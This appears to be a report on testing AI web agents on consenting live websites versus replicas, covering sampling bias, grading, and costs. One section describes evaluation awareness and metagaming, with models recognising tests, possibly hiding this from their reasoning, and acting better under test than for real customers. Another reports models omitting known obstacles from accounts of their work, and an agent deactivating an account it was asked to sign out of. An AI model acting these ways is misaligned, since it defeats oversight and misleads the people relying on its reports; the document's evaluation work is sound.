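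The first test, in September 2026, checked whether agents could read the home pages of 555 sites, all belonging to merchants that two payment companies had publicly named as clients. It used two automated visitors, a simple program that fetches pages and a full browser. Both gave their operator's name and did not hide that they were automated. At 105 sites, or 18.9%, neither could read the home page. That share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

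Refusals on this scale would be enough to make a score from volunteer sites noticeably too high. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks on sites that admit it, and sites that block it never volunteer. If 18.9% of sites block it, its success rate across all sites is about 57%, so the score from volunteer sites would be 13 points too high even if those sites were otherwise typical.

The 13 points would not apply to every agent. A browser assistant on a person's own computer, with that person approving each step, could read all three large merchants' sites that had turned away the declared visitors. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent no undeclared visitor for comparison, so they can't tell whether sites objected to agents that identify themselves, to any automated program, or to visitors from that network in Canada. Their visitors carried no cryptographic proof of identity, and a site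 might admit an agent that had it.

Missing information is harder to notice. In one case, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. The resort does state its cancellation rule exactly, and the rule doesn't suit the buyer, so the agent can decline the offer without knowing the total.

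The same gap appeared in a larger sample of 330 online merchants, nearly all retailers. Software could work out the full cost of an order from the public pages of only 18. For the rest, the tax was usually missing. The true number may be higher than 18, since an AI model that rechecked a sample of the software's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns agreed with only 57% of the failures the software had reported. Even so, many shops' pages don't give enough information to tell whether an order fits a strict budget. An agent that stops to ask its user is then behaving correctly, but a grader that expects a purchase will mark it wrong.

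A consenting operator can help the developer find the causes of these failures. The resort can tell the developer what it would have charged, which shows whether a booking went over budget. A shop can let the developer run the same 100 tasks twice, once with its bot checks on and once with them off. If the agent completes 40 tasks the first time and 70 the second, the checks account for about 30 of the 60 failures in the first run. The other 30 come from the agent's own mistakes or from information missing from the pages.

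### How a site changes once its operator has agreed

An operator can make its site easier than usual for agents by switching off bot checks. Correcting small faults in its pages can help just as much. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes tests by Merj, a consultancy that advises companies on their websites and so has a commercial interest in such problems. In one test, Merj deliberately gave two buttons misleading hidden labels, of the kind that screen readers read aloud to blind people. One agent, asked to save a document, clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

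A shop that found a mislabelled button before a test could correct the label in minutes, and the agent might then pass a task it had always failed. The correction would help the shop's blind customers and wouldn't be cheating, but the developer would learn little about shops that still have mislabelled buttons. The developer can detect such changes by saving copies of the shop's public pages before sending the invitation and comparing them with the pages on the day of the test.

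Staff may also pay more attention than usual during a test. Someone who knows about the test might release an order that the fraud software has held, when on an ordinary day it would have waited until the afternoon. The shop's observer should record every such intervention so that the developer doesn't count the order as the agent's unaided success.

### When the agent recognises a test

The agent may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given. An agent buying a frying pan would be metagaming if it considered how a grader would judge the order. Evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is an evaluation, is closely related.

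Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be increasing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which he says was already highly aware, sometimes without writing it down. He expects future Astra models always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. He bases this forecast on the direction of change and gives no rate for either model.

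A developer can search an agent's written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test". Finding none is weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, since OpenAI warns that metagaming may not remain visible in what a model writes.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested probably matters less for measuring skill than for measuring conduct. An agent that suspects a test still has to find a pan that works on an induction hob. But it might refuse to jump a queue in a test and then jump one for a real customer, as the agent that booked a gym class did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

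A real shop's website gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than a hastily built imitation does, because it has years of old pages and reviews from real customers. But the developer adds other clues, such as an invented name, a card number that works only in test mode, and an instruction worded like an exam question. On a consenting site, the developer could remove these clues from half of the tasks by using a real prepaid card and a request copied from an actual user, with that user's permission, and keep the usual set-up for the other half. If the agent behaves worse with fewer clues, the usual set-up has made it look better behaved than it is. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised both as tests.

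### What consent makes it possible to measure

#### Actions carried to the end

Testers who haven't asked a site for permission have to stop before the task is finished. ClawBench blocks the agent's final request. The merchant benchmark's visitors never opened a cart or a checkout, and De Valois-Franklin and colleagues leave those steps to a separately authorised test.

A test that stops early can miss information as well as mistakes. One merchant in the study sells a subscription that comes with hardware. No page before the order process listed the price of the hardware, the shipping or the tax, and the site's robots.txt closes the order process to automated visitors.

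On a consenting site, the agent can continue past that point. It might submit an order, learn that the shop can't deliver large items to the address, choose a different item, receive a confirmation email and cancel the next morning. Some mistakes happen only after the agent first clicks "Place order", so a tester who blocks that click will never see them. For example, if the page is slow to respond, the agent may click again and buy two pans.

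#### The site's own records

A grader usually works from screenshots and the agent's own account of what it did, which can be incomplete. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller relative, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they described their work. For example, an agent might report that it ordered the pan without mentioning that the delivery note wouldn't save.

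Clearer tasks make grading somewhat more reliable. After Akkil and colleagues rewrote WebVoyager's tasks and gave annotators written criteria for success, the annotators agreed with each other 95.9% of the time. But two annotators can agree about a screenshot and both be wrong about whether the order went through, because a page may show "Thank you" after a payment has failed.

The shop's database shows which item the agent ordered, the quantity, the delivery address and whether the payment went through. It can also show the steps the agent took. Zecchini notes that an agent that retries a form 11 times may look like an unusually persistent customer, but a shop that has marked the test accounts can count the agent's retries. The database doesn't show whether a garlic press was a good present for a keen cook, so a person still has to grade tasks that involve taste.

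#### Accounts that go back to the start

An agent's correct action often depends on the state of the account when the task begins. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *WebSP-Eval*, tested eight models on security and privacy settings at 28 live websites, with tasks such as turning off marketing cookies or ending old login sessions. If the cookies are already off, the agent should leave the switch alone. An agent that always clicks the switch once would get this wrong, but it would pass every task that starts with the cookies on. The researchers therefore included both starting points for on/off settings, which raised the number of tasks from 138 to 200.

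The models had a strong tendency to act even when a setting was already correct, and many failed more than 45% of the tasks involving an on/off switch.

Each run changes the account, so the next run would begin in a different state. Ramesh and colleagues found that creating a new account for every run doesn't scale, so they wrote a browser extension that records a person logging in and choosing the settings, then replays those steps before each run. This works without the site's help, but the recording identifies buttons by their position in the page's code, so a redesign can break it.

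They also had to leave out whole categories of site, including banks that ask for real identity details and sites that require a second login step, such as a code. And they couldn't protect the accounts from the agents. When asked to sign out of Pinterest, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account instead.

A consenting operator could reset each account directly in its database, supply codes for the second login step, and restore an account that an agent had closed. That would make it possible to test agents on some of the missing sites if their operators agreed, though a bank may be harder to persuade than a kitchenware shop because it has more to lose from a badly run test.

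#### Repeat runs

Ramesh and colleagues found that agents did not solve their tasks consistently across runs. Two agents with the same 70% success rate can differ a lot in consistency. One might always pass the same 70 of 100 tasks, while the other might have a 70% chance on every task and so would pass any given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time. A customer who books a table every week could rely on the first agent for most bookings, once they knew which ones it could handle, but would often have to correct the second.

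Repeat runs can show this only if the site stays the same, and live sites change. Akkil and colleagues describe how ESPN shows or hides sports depending on the visitor's location, and how visitors in the EU see cookie banners that others don't. More than 75 of the original WebVoyager tasks had fixed dates that have since passed. Some researchers moved the dates by eight months, while many didn't explain how they handled them. The choice affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. In the new version, software sets the dates relative to the day of the test, so a hotel stay might begin 20 days later.

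A tester can keep the dates and its own location constant without help, but it needs the operator to warn it about redesigns, keep enough of the test products in stock, and show every test account the same page while the shop is trying out two designs. The operator shouldn't have to freeze the site for months, since the agent would then be practising on an outdated version of the shop.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues repeated most of their checks on the 330 merchants a day later and found that 1.5% of the results had changed, across 28 merchants. A developer may therefore be able to make all five attempts at a task within a day or two, discard the few sites that changed, and return in the spring to test the new pages.

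### Correcting for who volunteered

Several remedies can reduce the bias in a panel, but most of them deal with only one cause of it.

#### Weighting by type of site

Suppose a panel has 90 shops and ten travel sites, with one task on each. The agent passes 72 of the shop tasks (80%) and four of the travel tasks (40%), for a raw score of 76%. If 40% of what users ask for involves travel, the developer can give the travel sites 40% of the weight. The score falls to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%.

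The correction makes the result less precise because ten sites determine 40% of it. The usual formula for unequal weights reduces the effective sample size from 100 sites to 50. Recruiting more travel sites would be better, but they may be the hardest to recruit if they are also the most likely to turn agents away.

Weighting also assumes that volunteers of one type resemble the other sites of that type. In the merchant benchmark, 29% of retail sites were unreadable to both declared visitors. If no such site joins the panel, giving more weight to the shops that did join can't make up for its absence. The developer would do better to weight by features that make a site hard for agents, such as a bot check or a compulsory login, but would still need at least a few volunteers with each feature.

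#### Inviting sites from a random list

A developer that advertises for volunteers doesn't know how many operators saw the advertisement and ignored it. If it instead invites 1,000 sites drawn at random from a list, it knows which ones didn't take part and can compare them with the ones that did.

The list has to resemble the sites that users visit. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined four large consumer brands in detail and found that three turned away declared agents, compared with about one in five in their sample of 555. Testing only famous brands would have suggested that most merchants shut agents out. They acknowledge that their larger sample also favours big brands.

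If only 50 of the 1,000 operators accept, the developer still has a group of volunteers, and v in the formula is still 5%. It can learn something about the rest by offering a higher fee to some of the operators who didn't reply. It should not ask those who said no again, because they have already answered. Suppose 40 more join, and the agent scores 70% on the first group's sites and 50% on the second's. The sites of the more reluctant operators are then harder for the agent, and the sites of those who never answered may be harder still.

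#### Keeping the date secret

An operator that agrees to a test on an undisclosed day within a three-month window can't prepare its site just before the test. It could still improve its checkout for the whole three months, though few shops would maintain a special version for that long.

The developer can measure the effect of preparation by announcing some rounds and not others. If it decides at random which rounds to announce, and the agent scores 75% in those and 65% in the rest, preparation adds about ten points. The one person at the shop who knows the dates of the unannounced rounds has to avoid helping.

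#### Changing pages only in the tester's browser

If the volunteers' sites are too easy, the developer can make them harder without changing the sites themselves. Guo and colleagues tested whether agents fall for "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. They wrote a browser extension that adds these designs to a live page after it reaches the browser, so only the person or agent using that browser sees them. In one example, the extension adds a fake "Start building your pizza" button marked "Sponsored" to a restaurant's page and records whether the agent clicks it.

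The researchers created 123 such additions and 313 tasks on 55 consumer sites, and tried them on five agents and 29 people. The vast majority of the people didn't notice that they had added anything to the sites. Both people and agents avoided pre-ticked options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. They did much better with more obvious tactics, including messages meant to shame them into accepting an offer, which they avoided more than 85% of the time.

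A developer could use the same method to add an awkward cookie banner or a confusing delivery menu to every site in a panel. By comparing the agent's results with those on each site's unaltered page, the developer can measure how many more tasks the agent fails because of the change. The shops' customers never see the altered pages, and the shops don't have to change their code.

The method can't imitate anything that happens on the site's server, such as a bot check that blocks the page or a payment that fails. It also depends on the developer knowing which difficulties are common on sites that didn't volunteer. The evidence that the changes look natural comes from people, and an agent that reads the page's code might spot an addition that a person would miss. Guo and colleagues worked on live sites, so anyone who uses the method for write actions has to check what each altered button does,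 because a relabelled button may still send an order.

#### A small check on the open web

The most direct way to compare an agent's success rates on volunteer sites and other sites is to try some easy tasks on both. For example, the agent could look up a product's price and return period on 100 volunteer sites and 100 others. If it succeeds on 80% of the volunteer sites and 65% of the others, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 400 sites in each group, the margin falls to about 6 points.

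Such a check can follow the rules of the merchant benchmark. Its declared visitors named their operator, sent about one request a second, and never opened cart, checkout, booking or login pages. If a site blocked them, they recorded the block and did not try to get around it. The home-page survey sent each site about five requests, far less of a burden than an abandoned checkout.

If a developer respects written refusals, the check can't include sites whose terms prohibit automated visits, and most large sites have such terms. The developer can count those sites without visiting them further, and report their share separately from the agent's success rate on the other sites.

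A gap in reading tasks is also only a rough guide to the gap in write actions. If the agent completes 70% of orders on panel sites, subtracting the 15-point reading gap suggests about 55% elsewhere. The real figure could be much lower, because sites often protect their booking and payment pages more heavily than their home pages. The developer can measure order completion directly only on sites that agree to test orders, so it has to present the 55% as a guess and the 70% as a result for willing sites.

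## What a panel of consenting sites would cost

The main alternative to a panel of 100 consenting sites is a set of 100 replicas, though a developer that finds the panel too expensive can also keep testing on real sites without asking their owners.

### How to build and grade a replica

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten replicas for a benchmark called WebStep, including a shop, a calendar and a food delivery site. They started from recordings of how real websites work and had the model Claude Opus 4.6 help turn these into code, with people checking and correcting the results. A shopping task then works like this:

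1. Software picks a template, such as adding a bag to the cart, and sets conditions, such as a price of at most $300 and a rating of at least 3.5.
2. It fills the shop with invented products, exactly one of which meets every condition. Some of the others look right in the search results but fail on a detail, such as the seller, that appears only on the product's own page.
3. The agent sees an ordinary web page. Each click goes to a program that updates the shop's records and redraws the page from them.
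4. When the agent finishes, the grader checks the records to see whether the right bag is in the cart.

The records cover every step, so they also show whether a failed agent never found the bag or found it and then made a mistake.

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated nearly all of this work. They gave an AI coding agent screenshots of a real site, and it wrote the pages, server software and database, then tested the copy in a browser and fixed the bugs it found. A model then wrote tasks, each with a short program that looks up the correct answer. For example, on a copy of an apartment-listing site, one task is to find the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when sorted by price, and the program runs the same search directly on the database.

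The average site took 83.5 minutes to build and cost $3.60, including the tasks. Of 136 sites, 39 failed. Four students who checked a small sample of the rest found that functions such as search and login worked about 90% of the time, but the automatic graders were right only 76% of the time. Most grading errors occurred because resetting a site changed its invented data, a problem the builders could detect by running the checking programs again.

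### Whether results carry over to live sites

Chae and colleagues trained two small models on 97 recreated sites, then tested them on 220 tasks on live sites that were not in the training set. One model's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and the other's from 11.4% to 24.6%, so some of the skill carried over. But training on a collection of existing data raised the second model's rate almost as much, to 24.1%, which Chae and colleagues attribute to overlap between that collection and the test. Both models also still failed at least three-quarters of the tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about today's much stronger agents.

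Evaluators need scores on replicas to predict scores on live sites. On WebStep's replicas, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 85.3% of the tasks and one using GPT-5.4 passed 82.7%. On ClawBench's live sites, the same two models passed 56.9% and 25.5% with the better harness. The gap between the models was less than three points on replicas and 31 points on live sites. The tasks and harnesses also differed, so replicas may account for only part of the difference between the two gaps.

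One grading rule could explain some of it. Chung and colleagues pass an agent that reaches the right item and has enough information to act, even if it never takes the final step, whereas ClawBench fails an agent that stops there.

WebStep's sites also lack personalised recommendations and content that depends on earlier visits. To find out how much these matter, a developer has to run the same tasks on a replica and on the original site. For tasks that end in an order, the developer needs the original site's operator to agree.

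### What replicas sell for

Kourabi and Patel reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. Some of the companies that sell these copies hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI had bought hundreds, and 200 at that price would cost $4 million. The buyer pays once and can reuse the copy for later models.

A replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, not including tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, so ten tasks for each of 100 sites would add $200,000 to $2 million. A panel of real sites would need tasks too, so their cost matters more for the budget than for the choice between replicas and real sites. A buyer that wants exclusive use of a replica pays four to five times the non-exclusive price.

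More recent reports show strong demand but give no price per site. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations. It also reports that another company, micro1, plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar products. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) reports that investors valued the replica builder Fleet at $750 million.

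Prices could still fall. Palazzolo writes in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that these companies seem to have no lasting advantage over their rivals. If a coding agent can make a rough copy for $3.60, a company charging $20,000 has to offer much better quality. Coding agents have also improved since Chae and colleagues did their work.

### Copying a site without asking

A replica keeps agents away from the real site, but its builder may not have asked the site's owner either. In the summer of 2025, lawyers at United Airlines noticed an almost perfect copy of the company's website, including its name and logo. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, explains that a small start-up, AGI, had built it to train agents. United sent a takedown notice alleging that the site violated its copyrights.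 AGI's founder, Div Garg, renamed the copy "Fly Unified" and removed the logo. AGI has also copied Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail as Omnizon, Staynb and Go Mail.

Changing the name may not resolve the copyright question. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the newspaper that training AI on such copies could violate copyright, but that courts may eventually decide the law permits it.

Training agents on the copy probably did United much less harm than training them on its real site would have, because no agent could hold a seat that a passenger wanted. But passengers were at some risk, because start-ups sometimes put replicas on the public internet to advertise them to AI companies, and a traveller could mistake a perfect copy for the airline's own site and type in a password.

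Chae and colleagues recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission, or inventing sites from templates. Permission to copy is a smaller favour than permission to test, because the operator doesn't have to watch agents or cancel orders. A panel agreement could include it at little extra cost. Some operators could also lend the private copy their engineers use to try out changes, which would run the site's real code but have no customers on it.

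Builders also need realistic material for their replicas. Gizmodo, citing Forbes, reports that start-ups closing down have sold their emails and Slack messages for $100,000 or more. The companies agreed to these sales, but the employees who wrote the messages were not party to them.

### What 100 consenting sites would cost

A panel costs money once to set up and then every year:

total cost = nJ + T(nF + M + R)

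n is the number of sites and T is the number of years. J is the cost of recruiting one site and agreeing a contract with it, and F is its yearly fee. M is the yearly cost of monitoring the tests, and R is a yearly reserve for restoring sites and paying for insurance. The formula omits the cost of running the agent because it is about the same on a panel as on replicas.

Suppose a developer wants 100 sites. All the amounts below are illustrative, since nobody is known to have run such a panel.

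| | Once | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and contracts, at $3,000 a site | $300,000 | |
| Fees, at $5,000 a site | | $500,000 |
| Monitoring | | $120,000 |
| Reserve for restoration and insurance | | $100,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $720,000 |

The kitchenware shop gives a rough check on these amounts.

- The shop's preparation and lawyer came to $1,500, which leaves $1,500 for the developer's own work in recruiting it. If only 5% of operators accept, the developer has to approach 2,000 of them, and it has $75 to spend on each. That pays for an hour and a half at $50 an hour, including the negotiations with those who accept, so $3,000 may be too low.
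- Once the shop is set up, another round of 200 runs costs it $500 in staff time. Adding $500 for the value of the results makes $1,000 a round, so $5,000 a year is generous for a shop like this one. A travel site with complicated bookings may want more.
- If the developer's observer works ten hours a round, as the shop's does, two rounds a year on 100 sites take 2,000 hours, or $100,000. The monitoring budget would not stretch to a third round.
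- With a 5% chance of a $6,000 loss in each round, 200 rounds would cause losses of about $60,000 a year. Accidents may not be spread evenly, however. The same agent visits every site, so one fault could disrupt dozens of them in a week. If the developer has promised each site up to $20,000, the worst case is $2 million, and it needs an insurer.

Two rounds on every site make 40,000 runs a year, at $18 each.

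The table compares the running total with the price of 100 simple replicas. The last row adds 10% of the purchase price every year to keep the replicas up to date.

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | $1.02 million | $1.74 million | $2.46 million |
| Replicas without upkeep | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Replicas with 10% upkeep | $2.2 million | $2.4 million | $2.6 million |

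If the replicas needed no upkeep, they would become cheaper than the panel after about two years and four months. Over three years, the panel is cheaper if upkeep costs more than about $153,000 a year, or 8% of the purchase price. A shop that redesigns its checkout every year could easily push upkeep above that, whereas a panel site is always up to date. The developer can also close a panel after one disappointing year, but it can't get its money back for replicas it no longer wants.

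These totals suit evaluation better than training. Training on all 7,400 of Chae and colleagues' tasks, with 64 attempts at each, would take 473,600 runs, which the panel would need almost 12 years to complete. Garg said training involves running thousands of agents at once, which a real website would block. On a replica, the extra runs require only computing time.

#### The assumption that matters most

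The next table shows how much more the panel costs over three years than replicas without upkeep, with one assumption changed at a time. With the original assumptions, the difference is $0.46 million. A minus sign means the panel is cheaper.

| Assumption | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a replica | $1.46 million | −$1.54 million |
| Yearly fee for each site | −$0.29 million | $1.96 million |
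| Monitoring | $0.28 million | $0.82 million |
| Recruitment and contracts | $0.31 million | $0.76 million |
| Reserve | $0.31 million | $0.76 million |

The price of a replica has the largest effect, and the estimate could easily be off by much more than a factor of two. If ten of the 100 sites are as complex as Slack, the replicas cost $4.8 million, and the panel stays cheaper than the replicas for more than six years. If $20,000 is the non-exclusive price, exclusive copies of 100 simple sites would cost $8 million to $10 million.

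At the other extreme, 100 working sites built by Chae and colleagues' method would cost about $500, including failed attempts. A developer couldn't rely on them as they are. For instance, the programs that check the tasks can't access payments or logins, so they couldn't confirm that an agent had paid for an order. If an engineer at $100 an hour spent two days repairing and checking each copy, the work would cost $160,000 for all 100, or $480,000 if the engineer started again every year for three years. The panel costs more than twice as much in its first year alone.

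For ordinary shops, I think copies like these will probably be cheaper than a panel, if they aren't already. A developer would then need a reason other than price to pay for real sites, such as finding out whether an order reaches the warehouse.

### The costs that uninvited testing leaves with sites

Testing without permission leaves the sites to cover their own costs, which makes it look cheaper than either option. A full run of ClawBench can cost about $1,150, and none of that goes to the 144 sites. They still pay for servers to answer the agents' requests, software to keep bots out and staff to deal with false orders. They may also lose sales of stock that agents hold, and pay fees for failed payments and for advertising that no customer sees.

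If 200 unmarked orders reach the kitchenware shop and its staff take ten minutes to recognise and cancel each one, the work takes 33 hours and costs the shop about $1,670. During a consented test, the staff spend ten hours on the same number of orders because they can tell which ones are false. Asking first therefore moves the cost to the developer and also reduces the part that comes from staff time.

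Most uninvited tests do much less damage than this. It would be hard to justify paying $18 a run to avoid one that only reads a few pages.

Tests are also a small, unmeasured part of the load that automated traffic puts on websites. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half of the traffic to sites that use its network is automated, and agents are the fastest-growing part. Agent traffic grew by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*, a Japanese report on a Cloudflare briefing in August 2026.

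Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published in November, lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) names disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an advertisement among the costs that fall on the site. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its list is mainly about agents that act for real customers, but one complaint applies just as much to tests: a site that sees only the agent doesn't know who is behind it, so it can't bill anyone.

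Cloudflare has announced wallets for AI agents, which Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, describes as extending paid access from crawlers to any caller. A panel could use such a system to pay its sites automatically. But charging per page wouldn't cover the cost of orders. At one cent a page, 200 runs of 30 pages would earn a shop only $60. Paying to read a page also doesn't give a visitor permission to place false orders.

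### What deals with large companies show

The agreements that AI developers already have with product companies, such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, suggest that money may not be what large companies want most. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI was in talks with Amazon about access to its shop, and that a deal might depend on OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud and chips. Amazon had good reason to bargain hard because customers who shop through an agent don't see its advertisements. A fee of $5,000 a year would not sway a company in that position. A panel would probably lack some of the largest shops, even if its fees were generous by the standards of small ones.

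Shopify supplies the software for many small shops, so one agreement with it could cover test accounts and cancellations for all the shops that wanted to join. This could bring the cost of recruiting a site well below $3,000. Each shop would still have to agree, and the developer would learn less from 100 shops with the same checkout than from 100 unrelated ones.

Google needs a panel less than its competitors do. Kourabi and Patel point out that it already owns products such as Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't have to copy them. They expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and X to restrict other companies' agents as much as they could, although competition law might limit this. If these companies do, a developer without such products will depend more on replicas and on smaller companies willing to help.

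### Who could run a panel

#### One developer

A large AI developer could easily afford a panel. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, and the first year of the 100-site panel would cost about 0.1% of that. One company can also start without waiting for its rivals to agree.

However, its results would be hard for anyone else to check. The developer would choose the sites and write the tasks, and it could leave out any scores it didn't like.

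#### An industry pool

Five developers could share a panel and pay $60,000 each for recruitment instead of $300,000. They would save less on other costs. If each developer wanted its own two rounds a year, the observers would work five times as many hours, and the kitchenware shop would have agents on its site on 40 mornings a year instead of eight. The developers could reduce both by testing all five agents in the same rounds, with fewer runs for each.

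Developers may not want to share sites. Some pay four to five times as much for a replica their rivals can't use, which suggests they value secrecy more than savings of this size. They might accept shared sites if each could keep its own tasks private. Companies that agree among themselves on what to pay websites could also breach competition law, so an independent manager should negotiate the fees.

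#### A public institute

A public body such as AISI could run the same tasks on every developer's agent and publish the results. Operators might trust it more than they would trust a company that wants to sell them something. The body could charge developers for each run, so that taxpayers wouldn't pay for product testing.

Public ownership doesn't make the tests safe, as AISI's incident in July 2026 showed. An institute would need the same network limits and observers as a company. It would also need several years of funding, because an operator that has spent 18 hours preparing for tests will be reluctant to do so again if the programme closes after the first round.

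I think an institute is the best choice for comparing developers, and a single developer's panel is the most likely to exist soon, because it needs nobody else's agreement.

#### Small academic teams

Few academic teams could afford a panel of their own. By the formula, ten sites would cost $102,000 in the first year. A team could instead pay for a single round on each of ten shops and do the recruiting and monitoring itself, but at $2,800 a shop that would still cost $28,000 and give an imprecise result. Copying 149 sites the way Chae and colleagues did would cost about $540.

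A team could do more on somebody else's panel. Running three tasks on each of 50 sites would take 150 runs and cost $2,700 at $18 each. That is more than twice the price of a ClawBench run, but many research grants could cover it. An institute or a pool could also let academics use mornings that no developer had booked for free. If developers run the pool, they shouldn't decide which academics get in, because a team that wants to publish an agent's failures would otherwise have to ask that agent's maker for permission.
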